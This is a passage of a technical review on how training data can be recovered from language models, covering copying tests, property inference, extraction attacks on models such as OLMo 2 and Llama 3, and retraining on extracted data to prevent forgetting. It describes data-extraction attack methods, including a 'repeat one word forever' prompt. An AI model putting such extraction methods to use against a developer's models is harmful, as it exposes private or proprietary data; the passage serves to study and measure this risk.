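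A model that copies occasionally can still have a value of c near one half. If a fraction f of the outputs are exact copies and the rest are like new examples from the source, then c = (1 + f)/2. Copying in 10 percent of outputs gives 0.55. With 1,000 outputs and 1,000 held-out examples, the standard error is about 0.013, so the test would detect this easily. Copying in 1 percent of outputs gives 0.505, and detecting that would take around 27,000 outputs and as many held-out examples.

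The comparison accounts for datasets full of similar questions. If a developer wrote many average-speed questions from one pattern, a new question from that pattern would also be close to the training set. An output that is just as close is therefore not evidence of copying, even if its similarity score is very high.

Pooling all the outputs can hide copying. Suppose half of a model's outputs are copied coding examples, and the other half are strange letters that are farther from the training set than any held-out example. Then c is exactly one half. Meehan and colleagues therefore divide the data into regions and test each one separately. In their standardised score, negative values indicate copying. A model trained on handwritten digits scored −8.54 in one region, where it copied, and +3.30 in another, where its images were unusually distant from the training data. *Data-Copying in Generative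 Models* (2023) examines the outputs around each training example. In simulations, its test detected copying that the test by regions had missed.

For instructions, task categories would be natural regions. Testing each category separately would also prevent a wrong mixture of tasks from looking like copying. Maths questions probably resemble one another more than letters do, so a model that writes too many maths questions could have a high c when the categories are pooled, without copying anything.

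The main practical difficulty is finding suitable held-out examples. Unused FLAN prompts, for example, would be a poor choice for OLMo 2 because the model may have seen them in base training. Barbero and colleagues' comparison of the user marker with the begin token does not show how close a held-out instruction from the same source would be.

*How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues, 2021) offers a test that needs no held-out examples. The test finds the training example nearest to an output and labels the output unauthentic if it is closer to that example than any other training example is. The authenticity score is the fraction of outputs that do not get this label. In a competition to produce artificial intensive-care records, the winning entry had only added noise to real records, and its authenticity score was among the lowest.

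The score is hard to interpret on its own because the rule also flags many new examples. It flags a new example whenever that example and its nearest training example are each other's nearest neighbours. This happens two times in three for random points on a line, and about half the time in many dimensions. Alaa and colleagues interpret a score of 0.4 to mean that 60 percent of patients may have had personal information exposed, but new records could produce a similar score. Scoring held-out examples the same way would provide a baseline.

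### What one example changes

Even a close copy does not prove that the model learned the text from that particular training example, since other examples may have taught it the same thing. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, isolate the effect of a single example by comparing models trained with and without it:

mem(x) = average accuracy on x with x in training − average accuracy on x without it

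Accuracy is the share of tokens in a document that the model predicts correctly. For each of three text collections, researchers trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about 2 million documents, so about 100 models trained on any given document and about 300 did not. A news report in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that training on it raised accuracy on it by 65 percentage points. Automatically written articles about stock options scored about 0.04, because models could learn their wording from near-identical articles. Each model went through its training data 60 times, so these scores are probably higher than ordinary training would give.

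By this measure, a model may hardly have memorised the question about the train even if it writes the question word for word, because the other four speed questions teach it the same pattern. An odd request that appears only once could have a high score. The measure is better suited to testing whether including one example made a difference than to testing whether a model can reproduce text that was in the dataset many times.

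Training hundreds of large models takes too much compute. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an approximation that needs less, which is to continue training from a saved checkpoint twice, once with a chosen sequence inserted and once without it.

### Leaks about the dataset as a whole

Revealing a dataset's category shares can breach confidentiality even if no single example leaks. A hospital might not want outsiders to learn what fraction of its patients have HIV, and a company might want to hide how much of its training data is code. *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (Suri and Evans, 2021) calls learning such facts from a model "distribution inference", and other papers call it "property inference".

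Inferring a property of the training distribution can be defined as a game. A data source has two possible versions, such as company emails of which either 80 or 50 percent are negative in tone. The trainer secretly picks one version, draws a dataset from it and trains a model. The adversary examines the model and guesses which version the trainer picked. The adversary's advantage is the difference between how often they guess "80 percent" when that is true and how often they guess it when it is false. Random guessing gives 0 and perfect guessing gives 1. Estimating the training mixture α is a harder task of the same kind, because the adversary has to find the shares without a list of options.

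Differential privacy, the standard mathematical guarantee for individuals' data, does not prevent this. It requires that adding or removing one example has little effect on the result of training. If D and D′ are datasets that differ in one example, A is the training procedure and O is any set of possible results, then

Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

where ε and δ are small numbers that set the strength of the guarantee. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, including an example can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. This limits how much a model can reveal about an example that appears only once.

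A category's share barely depends on any single example, so differential privacy does little to hide it. Suppose a developer with 100,000 examples publishes the number of coding examples after adding random noise. One example changes the count by at most 1, so noise with an average size of 1 is enough for ε = 1. The published share is then off by about 0.001 percentage points. Raising the coding share from 20 to 30 percent would require replacing 10,000 examples, and the guarantee for that many changes is too weak to hide the difference. Suri and Evans also cite earlier experiments in which differential privacy failed to stop distribution inference.

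Huang, Yadav and colleagues tested property inference on language models fine-tuned on conversations between patients and doctors. Women made up 30, 50 or 70 percent of the patients in the training data. To estimate that share, they prompted each model with openings such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question." and had GPT-4o label the patient's gender in 2,000 outputs per opening. For Llama-1, the average error was 2.6 percentage points when the model was fine-tuned with loss on all tokens and about 18 points with loss on the responses only.

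With masking, the estimates hardly depended on the training data, because the model still produced women about as often as it had before fine-tuning. For the datasets with 30 percent women, the error was 36.5 points, so the estimate must have been about 66.5 percent. Before fine-tuning, the same model had produced 64.2 percent women.

Masking reduced the accuracy of the estimates less when the property also showed in the doctor's response. For Llama-3 with masking, the estimated shares of mental and digestive disorders were off by 1.4 and 1.8 points, from true shares of 5.1 and 12.7 percent, but childbirth was off by 7.7 points from a true share of 10.6 percent. Task categories are usually visible in both instruction and response, since a coding request gets code in reply. Their shares may therefore be easier to estimate under masking than those of details found only in the prompt, though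 the childbirth error makes this uncertain.

Developers can also disguise shares after training. In *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) used preference tuning to push the share of women in a model's outputs towards 50 percent. For models trained with loss on all tokens, the error of the counting method rose from 3.5 to 17.4 points, worse than always guessing 50 percent. The models' scores on medical questions stayed about the same. The tuning does not aim to remove memorised examples, so a model whose mixture is disguised could still reproduce training texts.

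### Reconstructing the data or retraining a model

In *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) distinguish two reasons for wanting a model's training data. Reconstruction aims to recover the original text, while retraining aims to collect data that will produce a similarly capable model. They assume the attacker already knows all or part of either the instruction or the response and wants the other. The user-marker method does not require this knowledge.

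In a first test, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on a public instruction dataset and compared its responses to 10,000 queries with the responses used in training. None was identical, and the average BLEU score was 0.146. But in a check on 100 queries, when the model was given the correct response up to each point, it predicted the next token correctly 83 percent of the time. At that rate, if errors were independent, the model would reproduce a 50-token response perfectly only about once in 11,000 attempts. The 83 percent also includes tokens that any good model would predict, so only the amount by which it exceeds the rate for unseen responses indicates memory.

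Li and colleagues' method compares several possible continuations from the fine-tuned model with those of a base model. They tested it on models fine-tuned on 3,000 coding or maths examples. Given the full instruction, it recovered responses with an average BLEU score of 0.676 for coding and 0.445 for maths, compared with 0.651 and 0.390 for simply asking the model. Recovering instructions from complete responses was harder, with scores of 0.433 and 0.227, because many instructions could lead to the same response.

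The researchers also tried prompts unrelated to the data, such as a request to repeat one word forever. They counted 25 identical tokens in a row as a match, and 3.22 percent of 10,000 outputs matched the maths training data. They then read the matches and judged none of them genuine. More than three quarters were lists of answer options such as "(a) 15 (b) 16 (c) 17".

Models retrained on data from the new method scored on average 9.4 percent higher, in relative terms, than models retrained on responses from simple querying. A response can differ from the original and still be just as good for training. Reconstruction and retraining sometimes favoured different methods. An older extraction technique beat simple querying in 89 percent of the reconstruction tests but in only 5 of 20 retraining tests. Complete instructions gave the most faithful reconstructions of responses, but some models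 retrained on data from partial instructions did better than those retrained on data from complete instructions.

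## What the samples contain when checked against the real training data

Barbero and colleagues searched for training examples in samples from two models with public training data, OLMo 2 13B for instruction tuning and Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B for reinforcement learning. Both models wrote some training questions word for word, and many more of OLMo 2's outputs closely resembled a training example. The exact copies are hard to explain without memorisation, but the resemblances are weaker evidence of it because nobody seems to have measured how closely unseen questions from the same sources would resemble the training set.

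### How the matching worked

Barbero and colleagues started each OLMo 2 sample from the begin token and the user marker and sampled at temperature 1. They then looked for the training example closest to it in meaning:

1. Join the question and answer of each of the roughly 939,000 instruction-tuning examples into one text, remove the special tokens, and turn the text into a vector with Google's embedding model gemini-embedding-001.
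2. Turn each sample into a vector in the same way.
3. Compare each sample's vector with every training vector and keep the highest similarity.

The score of a sample x is therefore

s(x) = maxᵢ e(x) · e(tᵢ)

where tᵢ is the i-th training example and e(x) is the vector for text x. Every vector has length 1, so identical texts score 1. A sample counts as memorised if its score is above 0.95. For a million samples, this means about 940 billion comparisons, which gives chance resemblances many opportunities to occur.

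Barbero and colleagues also compared 100,000 samples with the training set character by character. They used the edit similarity described in the previous section and a variant, Indel similarity, which counts a substitution as a deletion plus an insertion and divides by the combined length of the two texts. At a threshold of 0.9, a negligible share of the samples matched. The share was much higher when they used embeddings and a million samples, and they estimate that string matching undercounts memorisation by a factor of at least ten. The larger number of samples does not explain the gap, because each sample's score depends only on that sample and the training set.

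The absolute amount is hard to judge from a factor of ten. If string matching flagged one sample in 10,000, ten times as many would still be one in 1,000. The paper plots the scores as histograms and gives no overall percentage for either method. The factor also depends on two thresholds on different scales, and would change if either moved. Barbero and colleagues compared two ways of counting matches, mainly on one model, but in the lay summary published with the 2026 conference version they write that models leak at least ten times more training data "than previously believed".

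### What a similarity of 0.95 means

Barbero and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.95 by inspecting pairs of texts by hand. They considered it a cautious value, above which any reasonable judge would see a match. They published some of these pairs, which range from copied questions to texts that only share a topic.

| Subject of the sample | Score | Shared with the nearest training example | Different |
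|---|---|---|---|
| Value of 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432 | 0.986 | Question, answer and solution | The four wrong options |
| Discount on sarees | 0.98 | Question, word for word | The wrong options and the final answer |
| Rounding to powers of 2 | 0.97 | Most of the task description | The numbers to round |
| Emily's height | 0.95 | Story and method | One starting height, a brother instead of a sister, the answer |
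| Linear equations | 0.95 | Layout and stock phrases | Every equation |
| Slices of a pizza | 0.94 | Method | Wording and numbers |
| Cost of renting a car | 0.90 | Setting and daily price | Most of the calculation |
| Song from a musical | 0.75 | General subject | The song, the musical and the question |

The first five pairs count as memorised. In the saree example, OLMo 2 repeated a garbled question that begins "The sale price sarees listed for Rs.400 after successive discount". It then chose the wrong option, 338, and ended its working with 324, although the correct answer is 342. A model that had learned only how discount questions work would be unlikely to produce the same garbled wording, so OLMo 2 appears to have memorised the text.

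Both texts in the pair about equations contain phrases such as "Solve this plz." and "Teacher asked me this", but they have no equations in common. OLMo 2 reproduced a template and filled it with new content, as it did with the task description about powers of 2.

The pizza problem falls just below the threshold. Both versions ask how many people ate two slices each, given the number of slices at the start and at the end, but they use different numbers and wording. This pair seems about as close in content as the two lists of equations, but only the equations reach the threshold. The threshold therefore doesn't separate copied questions from new questions of a familiar type.

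One sample may combine two training examples. Its task is to identify which of two sentences is nonsensical, one about putting out a fire with petrol and the other about using water. The nearest training example contains the same two sentences and the same explanation, but its task is to invent a question that fits a given answer. Another training example has the sample's opening question, but is about an elephant on a cupboard. OLMo 2 may have combined these examples itself, or the petrol question may have appeared in exactly this form in the base training data, since the search covered only the instruction-tuning set.

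Other researchers treat closeness in embedding space more cautiously. The paper *soft contamination*, which looks for benchmark questions in Olmo 3's training data, distinguishes exact duplicates, semantic duplicates (texts with the same meaning) and texts that are only close in embedding space. By that standard, the two questions about Emily are not obviously semantic duplicates, because the answer to one is 60 inches and the answer to the other is 61. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) uses a similar measure with another embedding model and a threshold of 0.8, and warns that the measure alone cannot distinguish leaked information from legitimate similarity.

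Barbero and colleagues openly count reproduced patterns and templates as memorisation. One reason to do so is that a developer may have paid for the design of a task as well as for each question. But this means their count includes texts that most readers would call new.

Samples that started from the user marker had a mean score of 0.892, close to the score of the two car rental problems. In one, a student pays a daily price and a charge per mile. In the other, a photographer pays for insurance and part of a repair. If the pairs discussed here are representative, an average sample resembles its nearest training example in subject and style, and the near copies are a minority.

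### Why string matching found so little

The arithmetic question in the table scores 0.986 by embedding but only 0.699 by edit similarity, so it fails the string test, even though OLMo 2 reproduced the question itself exactly. Both texts give 5184 as option E, and both solutions start with the odd abbreviation "Given Exp." and reduce the expression to 72². The edit similarity is low because the wrong options and some connecting phrases differ.

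Here OLMo 2 reproduced a particular question and its solution. Someone who knew only the type of question would have had to pick the same two bases, two exponents and divisor by chance. The answer options are new, so the model either had not stored the whole example or did not repeat all of it.

String matching performs even worse when one text contains a part that the other lacks. OLMo 2 wrote a short question about a bank loan and the answer 15000. The nearest training example has almost the same question, but adds five options and a worked solution. The edit similarity is 0.43 for the full texts and about 0.87 for the questions alone, which differ only in "S.I." for "simple interest", two missing words and a question mark.

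So part of the gap between the two methods comes from comparing questions and answers together. Barbero and colleagues also found that longer samples consistently get lower edit similarity, which supports this explanation. An exact search for the questions alone would have found the arithmetic and saree questions without relying on an embedding model or a hand-picked threshold. They do not report such a search for OLMo 2, so the number of training questions that the model wrote word for word remains unknown.

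### Which training examples the samples match

Coverage can be tiny even if every sample matches a training example. If a model wrote the saree question a million times, every sample would match, but together they would cover only one example out of 939,000.

Barbero and colleagues measured coverage by finding, for each training example, the most similar of the million samples. More sampling can only raise these similarity scores. The scores varied widely, and tended to be higher for examples that resemble text from earlier stages of training and for examples that occur in many versions, such as variants of the same reasoning problem.

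Memorization could explain both patterns. A model trained on 50 versions of a problem has had 50 chances to learn its wording, and more if the text also appeared in base training. Several of the published matches look like items from FLAN, with stock phrases such as "Random thoughts:" before the solution. FLAN was part of both OLMo 2's base training and its instruction tuning.

But repeated problem types would have closer matches than unusual requests even if the model remembered no individual question. Suppose a training set contains 500 lists of linear equations in the same layout, and each is within 0.95 of the others. One new list in that layout may match all 500 and raise coverage by 500 examples, even if it contains none of the original equations. An unusual request that occurs only once has no such neighbours, so the model would have to come close to its particular content to match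 it.

High coverage of repeated question types shows that the samples represent those parts of the dataset well, which helps someone who wants to know what kinds of tasks a developer used. To learn how much individual content the model reproduces, a researcher would have to group near-duplicates and count the distinct questions that appear word for word.

### Questions from reinforcement learning

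For Open-Reasoner-Zero, Barbero and colleagues used the opening of the model's plain-language template and drew 100,000 samples. They found several of the training questions word for word. They do not say how many. One asks for the quotient of

(3z⁴ − 4z³ + 5z² − 11z + 2) / (2 + 3z)

The model generated this question, worked through the division and gave the reference answer, z³ − 2z² + 3z − 17/3. The training data for this stage contain no reasoning, so the reasoning came from the model.

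This match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The question contains seven coefficients. If the model picked each one at random from the nonzero whole numbers between −12 and 12, it would produce a particular combination about once in 4.6 billion attempts. Even if all 100,000 samples were polynomial divisions and the training set contained 1,000 such questions, the expected number of chance matches would be about 0.02. The true figure is higher because real questions tend to use small numbers, but a match that includes the unusual order of "2 + 3z" is still strong evidence of memorisation.

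It is less clear when the model memorised the question, which may already have been in Qwen2.5's private pretraining data. Barbero and colleagues find the result surprising because reinforcement learning does not train the model to predict the question, and they cite earlier work that found it leads to less memorisation than instruction tuning. The result would be less surprising if Qwen2.5 had memorised the question before reinforcement learning.

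Many questions became more probable, as described earlier, which suggests that reinforcement learning at least made such questions more likely to appear. A simple control would be to give the base model the same template, draw another 100,000 samples and count the exact matches. If the base model produced nearly as many training questions, most of the memorization would come from pretraining.

### The missing comparison with unseen examples

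Barbero and colleagues would need a baseline, such as the scores of held-out examples, to support their claim that the samples are "far closer" to the training data than one would expect. The October 2025 paper and its appendices include no such baseline, and the 2026 lay summary does not mention one. No other group seems to have repeated the experiment with one.

A baseline is especially important for this dataset because so much of it follows templates. A list of equations in a familiar layout could score 0.95 even if nobody had written those equations before.

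Cooper and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the OLMo 2 study, Jamie Hayes, describe a way to choose a threshold from unseen examples. They apply it to the probabilities of training texts, but the same ranking would work for similarity scores. If a sample scores s, and there are N held-out examples, calculate

p = (1 + number of held-out examples that score at least s) / (N + 1)

A small p means that hardly any held-out examples come as close to the training set as the sample does. To limit false positives to 1 percent with 999 held-out examples, a researcher would use the tenth-highest held-out score as the threshold and count only samples that exceed it. That threshold might be 0.99 for a dataset full of near-identical questions and 0.90 for a more varied one. A threshold of 0.95 would be too lenient for the first dataset and stricter than necessary for the second, so the published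 count could be too high or too low.

With a fixed threshold, the researcher can subtract the share of held-out examples that score above it from the share of samples that do. If 20 percent of the samples and 15 percent of the held-out examples score above 0.95, only the difference of 5 percentage points suggests memorisation. In the Wikipedia test by Cooper and colleagues, this subtraction removes about a quarter of the exact 10-token matches.

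The held-out examples should also match the training examples in format and length. It is hard to be sure the model has never seen them. In the 50-token version of the Wikipedia test, the one apparently unseen passage that OLMo 2 reproduced turned out to be in its training data.

For OLMo 2, the easiest solution may be to split the existing instruction-tuning set at random, train on one half, and compare the new model's samples with both halves. Barbero and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on the full set for another experiment, so training on half of it should be feasible. Earlier exposure to FLAN would affect both halves about equally.

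Until someone does this, matches in wording and matches in meaning deserve different levels of confidence. The garbled saree question and the polynomial division are good evidence that these models can write memorised questions when given only the start of a template. The saree question is roughly 25 tokens long and very oddly phrased, and the model wrote it without being given any of its words.

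The other results depend on the missing baseline, including the estimate that string matching misses at least nine tenths of memorisation, the coverage figures, and the claim that the samples are closer to the training set than one would expect. Barbero and colleagues also suggest that their results show heavy use of training data even in reasoning tasks, although they cite earlier work that found such tasks rely more on generalisation than on memorisation. Their matches on school maths cannot establish this without a comparison with new school maths questions.

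### Could Llama 3's samples contain Meta's data?

Ding and Wang say that their method neither aims to extract exact training data nor can do so. They are right about the aim, but it does not follow that the method cannot extract such data. They sampled Llama 3 the same way Barbero and colleagues sampled OLMo 2, and the purpose of the sampling does not affect which texts the model produces.

Copying would have to be very rare for none of their 100,000 instructions to be a copy. If the model copied a training instruction once in 10,000 samples, they would expect about ten copies, and the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 22,000.

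The declaration is right in a narrower sense. Without Meta's data, neither they nor anyone else outside the company can tell which instructions are copies, so their method does not extract training data if "extract" means identifying training examples with confidence. But they also conclude that there is "no concern of proprietary data replication", even though a copied instruction would still be a copy if nobody recognised it.

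They generate new responses with Llama 3, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, three from each, and keep the highest-rated one, which makes the final dataset less likely to repeat Meta's original responses. However, they keep the instructions as Llama 3 wrote them.

Xu and colleagues are more careful, saying that they want to create public datasets "rather than extracting private training data". This describes their goal and leaves open what the samples contain. Their hypothesis about implicit memorisation concerns distributions, not particular texts. Barbero and colleagues present their results as confirming a conjecture in that paper that the samples might have been training data, but this goes further than the hypothesis Xu's team stated. The loose use of "extract" may have contributed to the confusion, since Xu's team also write in the abstract of the Magpie paper about extracting instruction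 data directly from a model.

The evidence from OLMo 2 makes it plausible that some of Llama 3's samples are copies, but it can't be used to estimate how many. OLMo 2's data contain many templated tasks, some of which its developers had also used in base training, and the closest matches occurred under these conditions. Meta's data may have less of this repetition. Xu and colleagues put Llama 3's post-training data at more than 10 million examples, compared with about 1.3 million across OLMo 2's three post-training stages, so Llama 3 may have memorised less of a typical example. However, Llama-3-70B-Instruct has over five times as many parameters as OLMo 2 13B, which gives it more capacity to memorise.

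*Retracing the Past* (2025) provides direct evidence that Llama-3-70B-Instruct can output memorised text. It reports success rates of 17 to 19 percent, allowing small deviations from the original text, for an attack that combines confusing prompts with extra fine-tuning. The results do not show that the text came from instruction tuning, and the attack is very different from sampling after the user marker.

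The training data for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct is also private, so outsiders can't check the model's samples against it. Barbero and colleagues print two of these samples, including a request for help with an error in Python's zip function, and say only that they resemble possible post-training data. The same description would suit Llama 3's samples. Meta could check those directly, because the million instructions in Magpie-Pro are public and the company could search its own dataset for them.

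## What training on the recovered data shows

One way to judge a recovered dataset is to train a model on it. Researchers have done this with fair success, both to copy a chat model's abilities into a base model and to keep a chat model from forgetting its general abilities during further training. However, a dataset can be good for training without resembling the original, partly because the new model learns a lot from the responses, whatever instructions they answer.

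### Copying abilities into a base model

In 2024, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3 8B on 300,000 Magpie pairs. They compared the result with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had gone through instruction tuning on more than 10 million examples and then preference tuning. Their main benchmark was AlpacaEval 2, in which a GPT model chooses between the tested model's answer and GPT-4 Turbo's answer to each of 805 user requests. The score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins, adjusted for the length of its answers. Arena-Hard works similarly, with 500 harder requests, and GSM8K consists of school maths problems.

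| Training data for Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own post-training | 22.92 | 20.6 | 71.72 |
| Magpie-Pro, 300,000 unfiltered pairs | 21.65 | 15.9 | Not reported |
| Magpie-Pro, 300,000 filtered pairs | 25.08 | 18.9 | 47.92 |
| WildChat, 652,000 conversations | 14.62 | 8.7 | 48.75 |
| OpenHermes 2.5, 1 million conversations | 12.89 | 8.2 | 67.02 |

Trained on the filtered data, the model slightly outscored Meta's on AlpacaEval 2 and came close on Arena-Hard, but was far behind in maths. Adding the 150,000 maths, coding and reasoning instructions described earlier raised its GSM8K score to 63.08.

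These scores don't show that Magpie recovered the distribution of Meta's data. Filtering makes the data less representative of what Llama 3 writes, yet it improved the AlpacaEval 2 score by more than three points. Xu and colleagues also trained base models from Alibaba's Qwen family on the filtered Llama 3 data. Qwen1.5-4B scored 9.10 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 5.89 for Alibaba's official chat version. Data sampled from Llama 3 can hardly reconstruct Alibaba's instruction data, so a model can match or beat its official version even if no one has recovered the original data.

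The responses also matter a great deal. Xu and colleagues had Qwen2-7B-Instruct, instead of Llama 3, answer filtered instructions from the 8B model. The AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 22.66 to 15.01, although they consider Qwen2 about as good as Llama 3 or slightly weaker. They call this a slight degradation and conclude that Magpie's success "depends little on the specific response generator used". A drop of a third seems more than slight, though 15.01 is still just above the score of the best public instruction dataset they tested.

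The instructions affect the score. Training on 100,000 Magpie examples led to a score of 20.17, while training on 100,000 Self-Instruct examples from the same Llama model led to 7.21. Magpie's instructions were more varied, which could explain the gap even if they don't resemble Meta's.

On TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, the model trained on filtered Magpie-Pro data refused 80 percent of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 93 percent for Meta's model. The samples seem to include too few safety prompts, which could explain the difference, but so could Meta's preference tuning.

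### Retraining OLMo 2 on its own samples

OLMo 2's instruction-tuning data are public, so Barbero and colleagues could make a more direct comparison. Using the same training settings, they fine-tuned the 7B base model on the original data and, separately, on the roughly 930,000 examples they had extracted from OLMo 2. The table also includes the developers' instruction-tuned checkpoint. All scores are percentages.

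| Benchmark | Released checkpoint | Retrained on original data | Trained on extracted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 49.5 | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 61.3 | 61.2 | 60.5 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 20.7 | 20.8 | 17.1 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 74.1 | 73.8 | 78.5 |
| PopQA (facts) | 23.6 | 25.3 | 24.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 48.6 | 51.1 | 55.3 |
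| IFEval (exact constraints on the answer) | 65.6 | 66.2 | 50.3 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 59.6 | 59.5 | 59.2 |

The first two columns of scores come from the same data yet differ by up to 2.5 points, so small differences in the last column mean little. The average score was 49.7 with the extracted data and 50.9 with the original data. But the extracted data scored about 16 points lower on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit.

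The fall fits Barbero and colleagues' suspicion that their samples contain too few instructions with exact constraints. This category is so small that leaving it out hardly changes an estimate of the training mixture, but users notice the missing skill in a model trained without it. Benchmarks can therefore reveal a gap in a recovered dataset. They are less useful for confirming that it matches the original, because many different datasets can lead to similar scores.

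The higher scores on school maths and TruthfulQA may partly reflect how the extracted data were produced. The original dataset contains responses from many sources, whereas OLMo 2 wrote the extracted ones. If these came from the finished model, they also reflect its preference tuning and reinforcement learning, so the new model may have gained some of the benefit of those stages. Barbero and colleagues also filtered and processed the samples with Gemini 2.5, a stronger model. Their comparison shows that the extracted data are a good substitute for the original data on most tests. It doesn't show how much of this depends on extraction, because they didn't train another copy on the same number of instructions from an unrelated source, with responses written by OLMo 2.

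In a similar test with reinforcement learning, they trained the Qwen2.5 7B base model on 57,000 of Open-Reasoner-Zero's questions and drew 100,000 samples from the trained model. They used Gemini 2.5 to remove invalid, incomplete and incorrect samples, then randomly chose 57,000 of the rest. On four maths benchmarks, a fresh copy of the base model trained on these samples did about as well as the model trained on the real questions.

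This is impressive for samples from a 7B model, but again there is no comparison with unrelated data. Another varied set of 57,000 maths problems might have worked equally well.

### Rehearsal with reconstructed instructions

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes parameters that the model also uses for other tasks, so it can lose abilities that the new data don't exercise. In *InstructReplay*, for example, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned SmolLM3-3B, a small chat model, on questions and short answers about recent biomedical articles. Its accuracy on the new questions rose by 21 percentage points, but its IFEval score fell from 71 to 9 percent. When asked for a letter encouraging a friend to vote, it wrote "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." Across three models and two subjects, the typical response to an IFEval prompt shrank from 190 words to 20. MMLU scores hardly changed,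 because that test only compared the probabilities the models gave to ready-made answers. The models had apparently kept much of their knowledge, but they no longer behaved like assistants.

Rehearsal counters this by mixing general data into the new training set. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) describes LAMOL, a 2020 method that used special tokens to make a language model generate its own rehearsal data. Ding and Wang later applied the idea of self-generated rehearsal data to a chat model whose original data are secret.

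Ding and Wang fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on a mix of 83 percent general data and 17 percent medical data. The general data consisted of their 100,000 instructions from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and the medical data was a private set of questions and answers. For each instruction, they generated nine responses with Llama 3, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and kept the one that the three models rated highest on average. For comparison, they replaced the general data with each of eight public instruction datasets, keeping the total size the same. The table shows results for their method, a simplified version of it and three of the eight public datasets.

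| General data in the mix | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | IFEval | MATH, hardest level | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before medical tuning | 46.74 | 4.92 | 80.99 | 23.34 | 39.00 |
| Reconstructed, best of nine responses | 46.73 | 4.88 | 81.93 | 23.29 | 39.21 |
| Reconstructed, one response from Llama 3 | 46.11 | 4.72 | 81.31 | 23.11 | 38.81 |
| Evol-Instruct | 45.76 | 4.64 | 82.52 | 22.30 | 38.81 |
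| WildChat | 45.83 | 4.12 | 81.32 | 22.11 | 38.35 |
| GenQA | 43.33 | 4.48 | 80.43 | 15.41 | 35.91 |

Medical tuning with the full method slightly raised the model's average score on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two difficult tests of knowledge and reasoning. Each of the eight public datasets lowered the average, to between 35.91 and 38.81.

The improvement over the original model comes entirely from IFEval, as the other three scores fell by 0.01 to 0.05 points. IFEval has 541 prompts, so if each counts equally, a gain of 0.94 points is about five prompts. The standard error of a single score near 81 percent is about 1.7 points. Ding and Wang give no error bars and trained only one model on each dataset, so the result is best read as showing no measurable loss. The drop of nearly eight points in maths with GenQA is much harder to attribute to chance.

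The simplified version is the fairest test of the instructions, because its responses all came from Llama 3 and were unfiltered. Its average of 38.81 matches that of Evol-Instruct, the best public dataset. Compared with Evol-Instruct, it preserved maths somewhat better but scored lower on IFEval. Letting Llama 3 write three responses and choose the best one raised the average to 39.06. Ding and Wang see the simplified version's score as a sign of "the fundamental importance of getting the instruction distribution right", but a public dataset not matched to Llama 3 did just as well, and the full method's advantage came from better responses. They acknowledge that using GPT-4 amounts to distillation, or training one model on another's outputs.

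The comparison with public datasets also changes both the instructions and the responses. Having Llama 3 answer the instructions in GenQA and Evol-Instruct would show how much of the difference comes from each.

Ding and Wang also report no medical scores, even though their abstract mentions better "task-specific performance". They give no results for a model trained on medical data alone, which would show how much forgetting there was to prevent. Their learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was a tenth of the one Shi and colleagues used, though suitable rates vary between models. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found that a low learning rate by itself reduces forgetting in small models. A model that had barely changed, and had learned little medicine, would also score about 39.

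### A rival explanation

Ding and Wang believe their data work because the data resemble what Meta used. Bansal and Sanghavi (2026), in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, give a mathematical reason to expect a benefit even without that resemblance. Training a model on its own samples helps keep it close to its current behaviour, whatever data produced that behaviour.

Write p₀ for the original model and p_θ for the model during fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the second distribution has moved from the first:

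KL(p₀ ‖ p_θ) = Σₓ p₀(x) · log( p₀(x) / p_θ(x) )

The sum runs over all possible texts x. It is zero if the two models give every text the same probability, and positive otherwise. Splitting the logarithm gives

KL(p₀ ‖ p_θ) = E[log p₀(x)] − E[log p_θ(x)]

where E is the average over texts that the original model writes. The first term does not change during fine-tuning. The second, with its minus sign, is the ordinary next-token loss on those texts. Minimising

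loss on the new data + λ · loss on the original model's samples

is therefore equivalent to minimising the loss on the new data plus λ times the KL divergence, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

This formula does not include the original training data. Suppose a model writes maths instructions 58 percent of the time, although maths made up 50 percent of its training data. The penalty is lowest if the model stays at 58 percent. Rehearsing the real data would instead pull it towards 50 percent.

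A similar result holds for chats. If x is an instruction sampled after the user marker, y is the model's own response and the loss covers only the response, the penalty is

Eₓ[ KL( p₀(y | x) ‖ p_θ(y | x) ) ]

This keeps the model's responses to its own instructions close to what they were. This account describes Ding and Wang's simplified version only approximately, because top-p sampling excludes some unlikely tokens. It doesn't describe the full method, which may also pull the model towards answers from GPT-4 or Qwen.

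### Tests with the model's own samples

Bansal and Sanghavi tested their idea on OLMo-1B, a base model with public pretraining data. They fine-tuned it on maths problems alone, maths problems mixed with real pretraining data, or maths problems mixed with text that OLMo-1B had generated from its begin token. The middle column of the table is the average of four general benchmarks.

| Training data | General benchmarks | GSM8K |
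|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.50 | 1.59 |
| Maths alone | 23.55 | 29.49 |
| Maths and real pretraining data, 1:1 | 24.73 | 15.09 |
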